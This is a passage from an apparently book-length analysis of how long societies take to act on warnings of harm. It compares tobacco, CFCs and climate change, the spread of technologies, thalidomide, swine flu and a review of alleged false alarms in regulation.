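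Fisher's fee is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't make the argument dishonest. He published it under his own name, named the third factor he had in mind and pointed to data that could count for or against it, so Cornfield could answer him. Manufactured doubt can use the same hypothesis, but its sponsors behave differently after it has been answered. The industry's lawyers were still paying for research on genes and lung disease long after Cornfield's 1959 answer, and they selected projects for their value in court.

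When the EPA assessed passive smoking, 69 of the 107 comments it received called its draft conclusions invalid, and 49 of those came from people with ties to the tobacco industry. Some of the industry's criticisms were valid, and Bero says they improved the revised report of 1992, though the volume of comments probably delayed it. Cornfield's arithmetic is also less useful for ruling out a hidden factor here, because the increase in risk is smaller. A large European study found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16 per cent. A hidden factor only 1.16 times as common in smokers' homes could in principle produce that increase, so scientists had to rely more on agreement between studies and on what they already knew about smoke.

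### Limits and smoking rates

The Surgeon General's report of January 1964 limited nothing by itself, but it put the government's authority behind the science. The smoking rates below come from the US government's national health surveys:

| Event | Date | American adults who smoked |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon General's report | 1964 | 42% (1965) |
| Warnings on packets | 1966 | 43% |
| End of cigarette advertising on radio and television | 1971 | 37% (1970) |
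| Minnesota restricts smoking in most indoor public places | 1975 | 37% (1974) |
| California bans smoking in most indoor workplaces | 1995 | 25% |
| World Health Organization's tobacco treaty adopted | 2003 | 22% |

After the studies of 1950, it took 16 years for the first packet warning to appear, 21 for the broadcasting ban and 45 for California's law. The first warning was weak, stating only that smoking "may be hazardous", and the smoking rate did not fall that year. The 2003 treaty commits its members to measures such as advertising bans and protection from smoke indoors, but the United States never ratified it. In 2004, Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all indoor workplaces, including pubs.

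Smoking declined both between these dates and after them, so the table can't show how much each limit achieved. By 1989, lower smoking rates had saved more than 750,000 American lives, according to a Surgeon General's estimate cited in *The Cigarette Century* (Brandt, 2007).

### How much of the delay was due to doubt?

Some of the delay came before the industry's campaign. Thun writes that in 1950 doctors and scientists were as unreceptive as the public, because most of them smoked. Graham's senior associate declared cigarettes harmless while smoking one. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* hesitated to print one of the 1950 studies because its design was unfamiliar. In Britain, where 80 per cent of men smoked, *Medicine and the Public* reports that an earlier statistical study had carried little weight because many people did not accept statistics as a legitimate explanation.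 Honest caution and habit can account for most of the delay before the larger studies were published in 1954.

The case for blaming the tobacco industry's campaign of doubt is strongest for the decade before 1964, when the evidence was already good and the companies were telling smokers that the question was open. But the campaign can't explain everything after 1964. The government had accepted the science by then, yet more than a third of American adults were still smoking ten years later.

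Addiction is an obvious reason, and it also made doubt more effective, since a smoker who has failed to stop has reason to welcome a scientist who thinks smoking may not be harmful. Brandt gives more attention to personal choice. Once packets carried a warning, the companies could argue that smokers knew the risk and had accepted it. Juries and judges agreed so consistently that by the early 1990s the industry had never paid anything to a smoker who sued. The argument depended on smokers being free to stop, which the companies privately had reason to doubt.

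There is less evidence that tax revenue caused delay. Governments earned money from every packet, so a finance minister might not have wanted sales to collapse. But a tax can also limit smoking, even without agreement about cancer. Doll and Hill mention that when Britain sharply raised tobacco duty in 1947, many people cut their smoking heavily, though they often reversed the cuts within months.

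Tobacco companies fit the weak form of the claim, since they kept the profit while their customers got cancer. Smokers do not fit it, because they were both the people at risk and the people who had to stop, so under the claim they should have quit quickly. They were slow to quit because smoking is addictive and because the cancer came 20 to 50 years after the first cigarette.

Evidence on passive smoking shifted the argument from smokers' choice to the harm done to others. A Japanese study linked passive smoking to lung cancer in 1981, the Surgeon General called it a cause of disease in 1986, and California's workplace smoking ban followed in 1995. Brandt argues that Americans tolerated risks people took by choice but had little patience with other people's smoke. The industry disputed the evidence on passive smoking with the methods it had used since the 1950s, but still lost in many states.

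## Ozone-depleting gases and greenhouse gases: two global warnings compared

A state that bans smoking in workplaces protects its own workers even if its neighbours do nothing. But chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and carbon dioxide spread through the whole atmosphere, so a country that stops releasing them is still harmed by other countries' emissions. Governments signed a treaty on CFCs 13 years after the first warning, and within another decade world production and use had fallen by over 80 per cent. Official warnings about carbon dioxide date from 1965, yet fossil fuels released about 70 per cent more of it in 2026 than in 1992, the year of the first climate treaty.

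### Two gases and how people came to use them

Ozone, a form of oxygen, absorbs most of the Sun's high-frequency ultraviolet radiation about 25 kilometres up. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to that height intact, but the ultraviolet radiation there breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. More ultraviolet radiation then reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts.

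Carbon dioxide lets sunlight in but absorbs some of the heat that the Earth gives off. By a standard approximation, the extra heating in watts per square metre is 5.35 × ln(*C*/*C*₀), where *C*₀ is the original concentration and *C* the new one. Doubling the concentration adds 3.7 watts. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts this year's concentration at 54 per cent above the pre-industrial level, which by this formula adds about 2.3 watts.

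Early refrigerators used toxic or flammable gases such as ammonia. Thomas Midgley of General Motors, who had led the search that produced leaded petrol, helped develop CFCs as a safer replacement in the late 1920s. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) dates their first commercial use to 1928, while DuPont, which became the largest producer, testified in 2007 that it introduced them in the 1930s. On either date, CFCs went on sale within a few years of their discovery. They were cheap, and manufacturers soon used them in spray cans and foam and to clean electronics.

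Fossil fuels spread much more slowly. Steam engines were pumping water out of British coal mines in 1712, but coal did not supply half of the world's energy until around 1900. Coal did far more work than muscle or firewood, but people first had to build the engines, railways and power stations that burned it, and that equipment later made fossil fuels hard to give up.

### From spray cans to a treaty

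In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, around 450,000 tonnes, were still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, worked out where the gases would go and in 1974 published the theory that chlorine from the CFCs would destroy ozone.

Spray cans were then the largest use of CFCs, and shoppers reacted before the government did. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the household products company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Congress passed a ban on CFC aerosols in 1977 that took effect in 1978, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries passed their own. The warning lag for American spray cans was four years.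 Manufacturers could switch to pump sprays at almost no cost.

DuPont fought the restrictions, saying that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. It asked for two or three years to settle the science and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, much as Robert Kehoe had promised for leaded petrol.

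When the EPA proposed in 1980 to restrict the remaining uses of CFCs, DuPont helped to organise an industry group against the plan. The group hardly needed to lobby, because the new Reagan administration disliked regulation and the National Academy of Sciences had lowered its estimate of ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent in its reports of 1982 and 1983. Some of the delay in the early 1980s therefore came from genuine changes in the science.

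In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Models had predicted a slow decline, and nobody could yet say whether chlorine or some natural process had caused the hole. Governments agreed to limit CFCs before anyone had proved the harm, signing the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998. Soon after the signing, aircraft measurements linked the hole to chlorine.

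Luck may also have helped. Dugoua cites Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, who stressed that the outcome was uncertain until the last minute. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancers removed, unexpectedly overruled opponents in his own administration. Britain, the main European opponent, had just handed over the rotating presidency of the European Community.

Governments soon tightened the protocol. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they added to it further. The United States moved its deadline forward to the end of 1995, 21 years after the first warning. The European Environment Agency reports that all 196 countries had ratified the protocol by September 2009. It expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state between 2050 and 2075, and cites a United Nations estimate that the protocol has prevented more than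 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. That estimate depends on a model in which, without the treaty, nearly half the ozone layer would have been lost by 2050.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont announced in September 1986 that it would support an international limit on CFC emissions. It still saw no immediate danger, but said that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth and that an answer might take decades. That summer, two of its scientists had calculated that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried.

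DuPont also had commercial reasons to support an international limit on CFCs. The aerosol ban had left American producers with more factories than they needed, and they had been unable to raise prices in real terms for over a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs, and few competitors had the skills to make them. Customers would not pay that much while CFCs were available, so the substitutes would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont also feared that without an international agreement, the United States would impose a stricter limit of its own, leaving European rivals unrestricted.

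On 24 March 1988, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that three weeks earlier DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, had seen no scientific need for dramatic cuts. In between, an international panel had found that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. A DuPont official testified that nobody discussed the decision's financial effect that week.

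He may well have been right about that week. The panel's findings explain the timing better than profit does, because DuPont's commercial prospects had not changed in three weeks. But Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had made the important choice in 1986, after which giving up CFCs no longer threatened its future. DuPont officials, who helped them, denied that expiring patents had influenced the decision.

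The plan did not work out entirely as DuPont hoped. Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs and set limits on some of the substitutes. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to make circuit boards that needed no cleaning, rather than wait for a new solvent. As a result, DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

### Which came first, the substitutes or the treaty?

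A common explanation for the Montreal Protocol is that the industry already had substitutes and so had little to lose. Dugoua tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. If companies had found substitutes before 1987, their patents should have appeared before then.

Few did. Dugoua compared the candidates with other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone and estimated that the protocol raised the number of patents by about 400 per cent and of articles by about 500 per cent. A second method, which weights the other chemicals to build a closer comparison group, gives smaller increases of 135 and 180 per cent. The number of patents climbed gradually after the treaty was signed, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions until it made them valuable. If they had, they would have filed a burst of patents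 straight after signing.

Other evidence suggests that the substitutes weren't ready. Manufacturers had stopped most of their research around 1981, when they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. In 1986 DuPont said that it had no market or regulatory incentive to sell them, and that bringing them to market would take about five years. In March 1988 the home appliance industry was still "pinning its hopes on Du Pont" for a refrigerant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

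The usual explanation is still partly right. Negotiators did not have the replacement products, but they had a good idea of where to look. Chemists had known the molecules on paper since the 1930s, and one was already in large-scale production. Recycling also offered cheap early cuts. Negotiators could therefore reasonably expect halving CFC use to be affordable.

Dugoua's figures also do not show that the treaty caused the whole rise in patents. The rise became statistically significant only in 1989, after the panel's report and DuPont's decision to stop production, both of which would have encouraged research. DuPont had begun to move towards substitutes in 1986, when it expected regulation but there was no treaty yet. The patents are therefore better evidence for the effect of a credible threat of limits than for the effect of the treaty itself. Consumer pressure is a less likely cause,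 because patents also rose for chemicals that shoppers never encountered. The catalytic converter was also a response to limits.

### Sixty years of climate warnings

In 1965 a committee of scientists told President Lyndon Johnson that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might measurably change the climate by 2000. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

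Governments adopted a climate convention in 1992, but it set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The United States never ratified it, and China and India had no targets. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country has a target, but each chooses its own and faces no penalty for missing it. The agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and if possible to 1.5°C.

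The Kyoto Protocol was adopted 32 years after the 1965 report, and its targets began to apply 11 years later. If an effective limit means one that brings a lasting fall in the world's emissions, the warning lag is 61 years and still growing. Some places have made more progress, however. The Global Carbon Project expects emissions in the European Union to fall by 1.5 per cent this year, and reports that countries on every continent are cutting emissions while their economies grow.

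Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) reports that worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are projected to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, with a range from a 1.5 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent rise. Oil accounts for much of the expected fall, probably because the Iran conflict disrupted supplies. Emissions from deforestation, peat fires and other changes in land use are rising, and including them brings the total to 43.3 billion tonnes, half a billion more than in 2025. At that rate, the world will use up its remaining allowance for limiting warming to 1.5°C in about three and a half years.

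dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) reports the United Nations' estimate of the gap. To bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall 45 per cent below their 2025 level by 2035. The measures that countries have planned would achieve at most 15 per cent.

The annual climate conference, held in Antalya in November 2026, ended without an overall agreement. According to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a small group of countries blocked any mention of fossil fuels, while a larger group refused a text without one. Decisions need consensus, so either group could stop the deal. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) puts most of the blame on the European Union and says many developing countries would have accepted the weaker text. Chatterjee and Kung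 write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of those countries.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

Oil companies had their own research. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked every known projection of global temperature that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, had reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five published papers. Company scientists had produced 12 of the projections with their own models, mostly together with academics, and had taken the other four from outside research.

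For each projection, Supran and colleagues compared the predicted rate of warming with the rate observed up to 2019. Ten of the 16 (63 per cent) agreed with the observations within the margin of error. Several projections were high and low versions of the same forecast, and counting each graph or table only once gives ten out of 12 (83 per cent). On average, the scientists had predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as independent researchers had.

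A *skill score* measures how much better a forecast did than assuming no change. If that assumption is off from the true temperature by 0.5°C on average and a forecast is off by 0.1°C, the forecast's error is four fifths smaller, so it scores 80 per cent. The company's models averaged 72 per cent. The three forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

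A forecast with wide error bars passes the first test more easily, so the figure of 63 to 83 per cent does not measure precision. Two of the three researchers have also given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies. But the method had already been used on academic models, and the company documents are public.

ExxonMobil's leaders, however, publicly questioned climate forecasts. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. This looks like manufactured doubt of the kind tobacco companies had financed. But Exxon's scientists knew about as much as those in universities and government, and they published some of their best forecasts, so the campaign doesn't show that the company had kept a secret that would have changed policy. Governments could have acted on their own scientists' advice, so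 the campaign probably did more to weaken public support for limits than to keep officials uninformed.

### The collective-action problem in numbers

Even governments that accept the science have a reason to wait for others to act. Suppose two equal countries must each decide whether to cut emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 3 units and gives each country 2 units of benefit.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
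|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 1, B gains 2 |
| **A does not cut** | A gains 2, B loses 1 | Both get 0 |

Whatever B does, A is one unit better off if it does not cut. The same is true for B, so neither cuts and both gain nothing, although each would have gained 1 if both had cut. With nearly 200 countries, the incentive not to cut is stronger. If avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs a country $20 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide, a country that suffers 2 per cent of the damage saves itself only $2. This is the weak form of the claim, applied to countries instead of factory owners.

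If a cut costs a country 1 unit instead of 3, the country gains 1 unit by acting alone, so it doesn't need a treaty.

Trade penalties can also help. Suppose a country that cuts imposes a penalty worth 2 units on one that does not. If B cuts, A now gains 1 by cutting and gets 0 by refusing, so it cuts too. But if B does not cut, A would still lose by cutting alone. Penalties can therefore hold an agreement together once enough countries have joined, but they don't give the first ones a reason to join.

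Some economists conclude from models like this that countries sign environmental treaties only when the cuts are so cheap that the countries would have made most of them anyway. Dugoua argues that the models leave out innovation. A modest but binding first limit makes companies look for substitutes, the substitutes make the next cut cheaper, and governments can then agree on a stricter limit. The increasingly strict limits agreed in Montreal, London and Copenhagen fit this account.

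### Why CFCs were easier to limit

The two problems differed in almost every respect that matters in the payoff table:

| | CFCs | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Fewer than half a dozen large ones | Thousands of companies, and states that live on the income |
| Substitutes at the first treaty | Known chemicals, about five years from sale | Expensive or unsuitable for most uses |
| Cost to users | A small part of the price of a refrigerator | A large part of the cost of power, transport and steel |
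| Visible harm | A hole in the ozone layer | A gradual trend, hard to tell from natural variation |
| Trade penalties | Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty | None in the treaties |
| Aid to poorer countries | A dedicated fund, agreed in 1990 | Large promises and disputes over how to count them |

Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, because nearly all of them favoured action on CFCs. A comparison within the ozone case is more useful. Spray cans and refrigerators released the same kinds of gas, and the scientific evidence was the same for both. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans within four years of the warning, but didn't limit them in refrigerators for at least another nine. The obvious explanation is cost, since spray cans had a cheap alternative.

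Who the producers were also mattered. DuPont could expect to sell the replacement for its own product, but an oil company has no such advantage in selling solar panels. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would be harder because its costs fall on a few while its benefits are spread across many.

Estimates of the cost of climate change also depend on how much people value the future. According to the European Environment Agency's summary, the economist Nicholas Stern's review for the British government put the cost of stabilising greenhouse gases at about 1 per cent of the world's annual output, with 3.5 per cent as the likely upper limit. The cost of inaction is equivalent to 14.7 per cent of output at a discount rate of 1.3 per cent, but only 4.2 per cent at a rate of 2.8 per cent. Inaction costs more than stabilisation at both rates, but at the higher rate the difference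 is small enough to dispute.

In 1985, people saw damage to the ozone layer long before most of the illness it was expected to cause. Hardly anyone lives under the Antarctic ozone hole, and skin cancers from extra ultraviolet radiation are expected to peak about 60 years after exposure. Exxon's scientists had predicted that researchers would first detect human-caused warming around 2000, so governments negotiated both the 1992 climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol without comparable visible evidence.

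Poorer countries had little reason to join either effort without help. Industrial countries were using more than 80 per cent of the world's CFCs, and developing countries said they had not caused the problem. The fund agreed in London brought them into the ozone effort. At climate talks in 2025, governments promised to triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035. The Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that a year later they could not agree on the starting figure. Trade penalties are contentious too. The European Union has introduced a charge on the carbon released in making certain imports, and Chatterjee and Kung report that developing countries object to it as a unilateral measure.

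The ozone treaty has done more for the climate than Kyoto required, because CFCs also trap heat. The European Environment Agency estimates that over two decades the treaty prevented emissions equivalent to about 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than five years of fossil emissions at today's rate. Some of the replacements for CFCs, called hydrofluorocarbons, do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to cut those as well.

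### When solar power became cheap

The cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90 per cent in the decade to 2019. As with the CFC substitutes, policy came before the low price. Germany began paying generous rates for solar electricity in 2000, when solar power was far too expensive to compete. The resulting demand encouraged manufacturers, later mainly in China, to build larger factories and improve their methods.

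A power company that once needed a law or a subsidy to choose solar panels may now choose them to save money. This part of limiting carbon dioxide has become an efficiency finding and spreads as other efficiency findings do. In the payoff table, the cost of a cut has dropped from 3 to 1, so a country can gain by acting alone. The Global Carbon Project calculates that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in world energy demand. Half of the emissions they avoid are in China, which has no binding international target.

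Cheap solar panels give companies a reason to build fewer new coal plants, but much less reason to close one they have already paid for. They also do nothing about peat fires, and they can't supply power at night without storage. Global coal emissions are still set to rise by 0.6 per cent in 2026, and India's total fossil emissions by 4.4 per cent.

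## Slow efficiency findings, fast limits and false alarms

Power companies now buy solar panels to save money, but Bell Labs made the first silicon solar cell in 1954. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, estimate that countries took an average of 56 years to adopt solar power after its invention, slightly longer than the United States took to act on the first warning about leaded petrol. Other warnings have led to a product being taken off the market in less than two weeks.

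### How long inventions take to travel

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Records often don't show when a technology first reached a country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew afterward. Use of a new technology grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country where it is still growing quickly probably started late.

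In the 2008 draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn obtained precise and plausible estimates for about two thirds of the 1,278 country-technology pairs. The lags varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies explained 54 per cent of the variation, and differences between countries 18 per cent.

Fink and colleagues applied a later version of the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years:

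| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Tractor | 1892 | 65 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lag is about 1.1 per cent shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, or two thirds shorter over a century. Part of this fall may be an artefact, because the 4G data end in 2023 and no country could show a lag of more than 14 years.

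These figures show that useful inventions don't always spread quickly, but they are a poor comparison for the warning lags in earlier cases. They are measured from invention, when a technology may be far too expensive to use, and they include countries too poor to buy it. Rich countries often adopted decades before the average. A fairer comparison would use a single country and a technology that was already profitable.

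### Electric motors in old factories

American factories meet both conditions. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of their mechanical power, according to Paul David (1990), and the share took roughly two more decades to reach half. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at nearly 80 per cent by 1929.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, they often used them to turn sections of the old shafts. This saved some fuel, but energy made up at most 3 per cent of production costs. Giving each machine its own motor brought the larger gain, because managers could then place machines in the order of the work, put the factory on a single floor and stop one section without stopping the rest.

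To get that gain, an owner had to abandon a building and machinery that still worked, which was seldom profitable. The change came in the 1920s, when electricity was cheaper and firms were investing in new plants. Manufacturing productivity, which had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for three decades, then grew by more than 5 per cent a year. David and Wright attribute part of this increase to a sharp rise in wages after mass immigration from Europe ended.

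Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina. The share using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926, and the mills that switched increased their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Mills with waterwheels switched less readily than mills with steam engines, and partnerships less readily than corporations, which could probably raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant helped, but only within about 30 kilometres. Lock-in was enough to delay electricity without a campaign against it, much as it slowed the removal of asbestos from chlorine plants.

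### A cutting die that workers disliked

Sunk investment cannot explain the slow adoption of a cost-saving metal die in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes 30 million footballs a year. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented the die, which fits more pentagons onto each sheet of artificial leather, and describe it in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017). It cut the cost of leather per pentagon by almost 7 per cent and total costs by about 1 per cent. With an average profit margin of 8 per cent, that would raise a typical firm's profit by more than a tenth.

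In May 2012 they gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. They gave another 18 firms $300 in cash, the value of the die, and gave 79 firms nothing. After 15 months, only five of the 35 had used the die to make more than 1,000 balls. One large firm that had received nothing had bought 40 dies.

That firm paid its workers a monthly salary with a bonus, while more than 90 per cent of firms paid by the piece. The new die slowed cutters down while they learned to use it, so those on piece rates lost money, while the owner kept the savings. Some of these cutters told their employers that the die didn't work well.

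Atkin and colleagues tested this explanation in September 2013 on the 31 firms still in business. They reminded all the owners of the die's benefits. In 15 firms they also offered one cutter and one printer about a month's pay each if the workers could show the owner that they had mastered the die. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted it. Within six months, five of the 13 where workers were offered the payment had done so, and none of the other 13 had. The sample is small, but the difference is statistically significant. The two payments came to $270, and the median firm stood to save $413 a month, so an owner who had made the payments could have recovered the money in three weeks.

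The reasoning behind the weak form of the claim also applies to the cutters, although they resisted an efficiency finding rather than a limit. The owner kept the gain, while the cutters were worse off and controlled what the owner knew.

### Good management left unused

A second experiment is harder to explain this way. In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) studied 28 plants belonging to 17 family-owned textile firms near Mumbai. The firms neglected practices standard in richer countries. For example, 93 per cent of the plants chosen for help recorded quality defects, but only 29 per cent checked the records daily, and none had a standard way of acting on them.

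Consultants spent a month at every plant and recommended changes from a list of 38 practices. Randomly chosen firms then received four more months of help. Adoption rose by 38 percentage points in the plants that got the extra help and by 12 points in the plants that got only the recommendations. Productivity rose by about 17 per cent in the plants with extra help, and Bloom and colleagues estimate that their annual profit per plant rose by $325,000, roughly doubling.

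*Does Management Matter?*, the first account of the experiment, gives lack of information as the main reason the firms had not made these changes before. But the comparison plants also had a detailed written diagnosis and acted on it much less, so knowing what to do was apparently not enough without someone there to help.

When the consultants returned in 2017, the plants they had helped had lost about 40 per cent of their improvement, often because a manager had left or the directors were busy. Their output per worker was still 35 per cent higher than in the comparison group. The firms had copied the new practices to their other plants, but few practices could be shown to have spread from one firm to another. The owners would have kept the gain, so the weak form cannot explain their neglect, just as it could not explain employers' attachment to long working hours.

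### Eleven days in November

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in October 1957. Women also took it for morning sickness. On 15 November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz telephoned the company to say he suspected the drug of causing severe limb defects in babies. Grünenthal at first offered only a warning label. It withdrew the drug after a Sunday newspaper reported the suspicion on 26 November, eleven days after the call.

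By then the drug had been on sale for four years and had injured about 10,000 children worldwide. The response was quick only after someone recognised the cause. Japanese manufacturers did not recall their versions until September 1962.

Thalidomide's birth defects appeared soon after exposure, because mothers took the tablets early in pregnancy and the harm was plain at birth. The defects were so rare that a cluster of them stood out, and doctors could ask the mothers what they had taken. The response to an earlier warning about the drug shows how much this mattered. Doctors had been reporting since 1959 that thalidomide damaged the nerves of adults who took it for months. Grünenthal, the manufacturer, disputed the reports, and by the summer of 1961 the only restriction was a prescription requirement in some German states. Numb hands and feet have many causes, and they alarmed newspaper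 readers less than injured babies did.

In the United States, unlike in West Germany, companies had to prove to the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it. In November 1960 Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, told the company applying to sell thalidomide that its safety data were inadequate. She asked for more data after learning early in 1961 that the drug had caused nerve damage, and it never went on general sale in the United States.

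### Swine flu and the vaccine

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. According to Hansen and Tickner, this frightened officials because the virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

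Vaccination is a form of prevention, but it isn't a limit because it restricts nobody. The decision to vaccinate took only two months and was defensible. The 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion, so spending $135 million was worthwhile if it had at least about a 3.5 per cent chance of preventing a repeat. Officials handled doubts less well. One adviser suggested storing the vaccine until the flu reappeared, but his committee never properly discussed the idea. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom had minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely.

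The flu never came back, but officials soon had to limit use of the vaccine. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. It affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government suspended the programme less than three months after the first injections, by which time 40 million people had been vaccinated.

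The illness appeared within weeks and was unusual enough for doctors to notice. The agency that counted the cases also ran the programme, so it did not have to persuade anyone else to stop it. Stopping also seemed to do little harm, since there was no flu to prevent. The government still faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in compensation.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Swine flu is one of the few genuine false alarms in Hansen and Tickner's review. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called needless regulation, and collected 88, most of them from four publications. They then applied the strict definition of a false alarm, which requires that a government took measures, and defined "high confidence" that the risk did not exist as 67 per cent or more. They looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national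 reviews and finally at individual studies.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

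Nitrites show why the review separates trade-offs from false alarms. They can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal food poisoning. American officials rejected a ban in the 1970s and instead made bacon producers use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction.

The false alarms other than swine flu had little in common. In 1968 the United States withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after animals fed on irradiated food had fewer surviving young, and it approved no new uses of food irradiation until the 1980s. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a disease to ruin much of the crop. The disease returned but did far less damage than the year before. In 1977 the United States required warnings on saccharin because the sweetener caused bladder cancer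 in rats. Scientists later judged the mechanism irrelevant to people.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their review is good evidence that critics of regulation often choose bad examples, since 28 of the 88 cases described as myths were real dangers. It cannot show how often regulators are wrong, because the cases are a list of complaints rather than a sample of regulations.

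The count of four also depends on a demanding definition. If half of the undecided risks turned out not to exist, and governments had acted on every risk in that half, the total would rise to 20. Proving safety with high confidence is difficult. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. In 2024, a review for the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

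The review also leaves out harm from false alarms that did not lead to regulation. The maker of Bendectin, an American medicine for morning sickness, stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects, although the FDA had not banned it. Later studies found no link between the drug and birth defects, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. Because of the false alarm, pregnant women went without an approved treatment for thirty years.

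### Benefits that nobody sees

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made such losses central to his case against precaution. He argued that societies become safer mainly by trying new things and correcting their mistakes, so a rule that forbids a trial until somebody proves it harmless also prevents the discoveries that would have come from it.

Suppose a regulator holds back ten new medicines for two years of extra tests. One would have killed 500 people in that time, and each of the other nine would have saved 100 people a year. The delay prevents 500 deaths but causes 1,800. Newspapers can name the people killed by a bad drug, but patients who die because a good drug was delayed look like any others who died of the disease.

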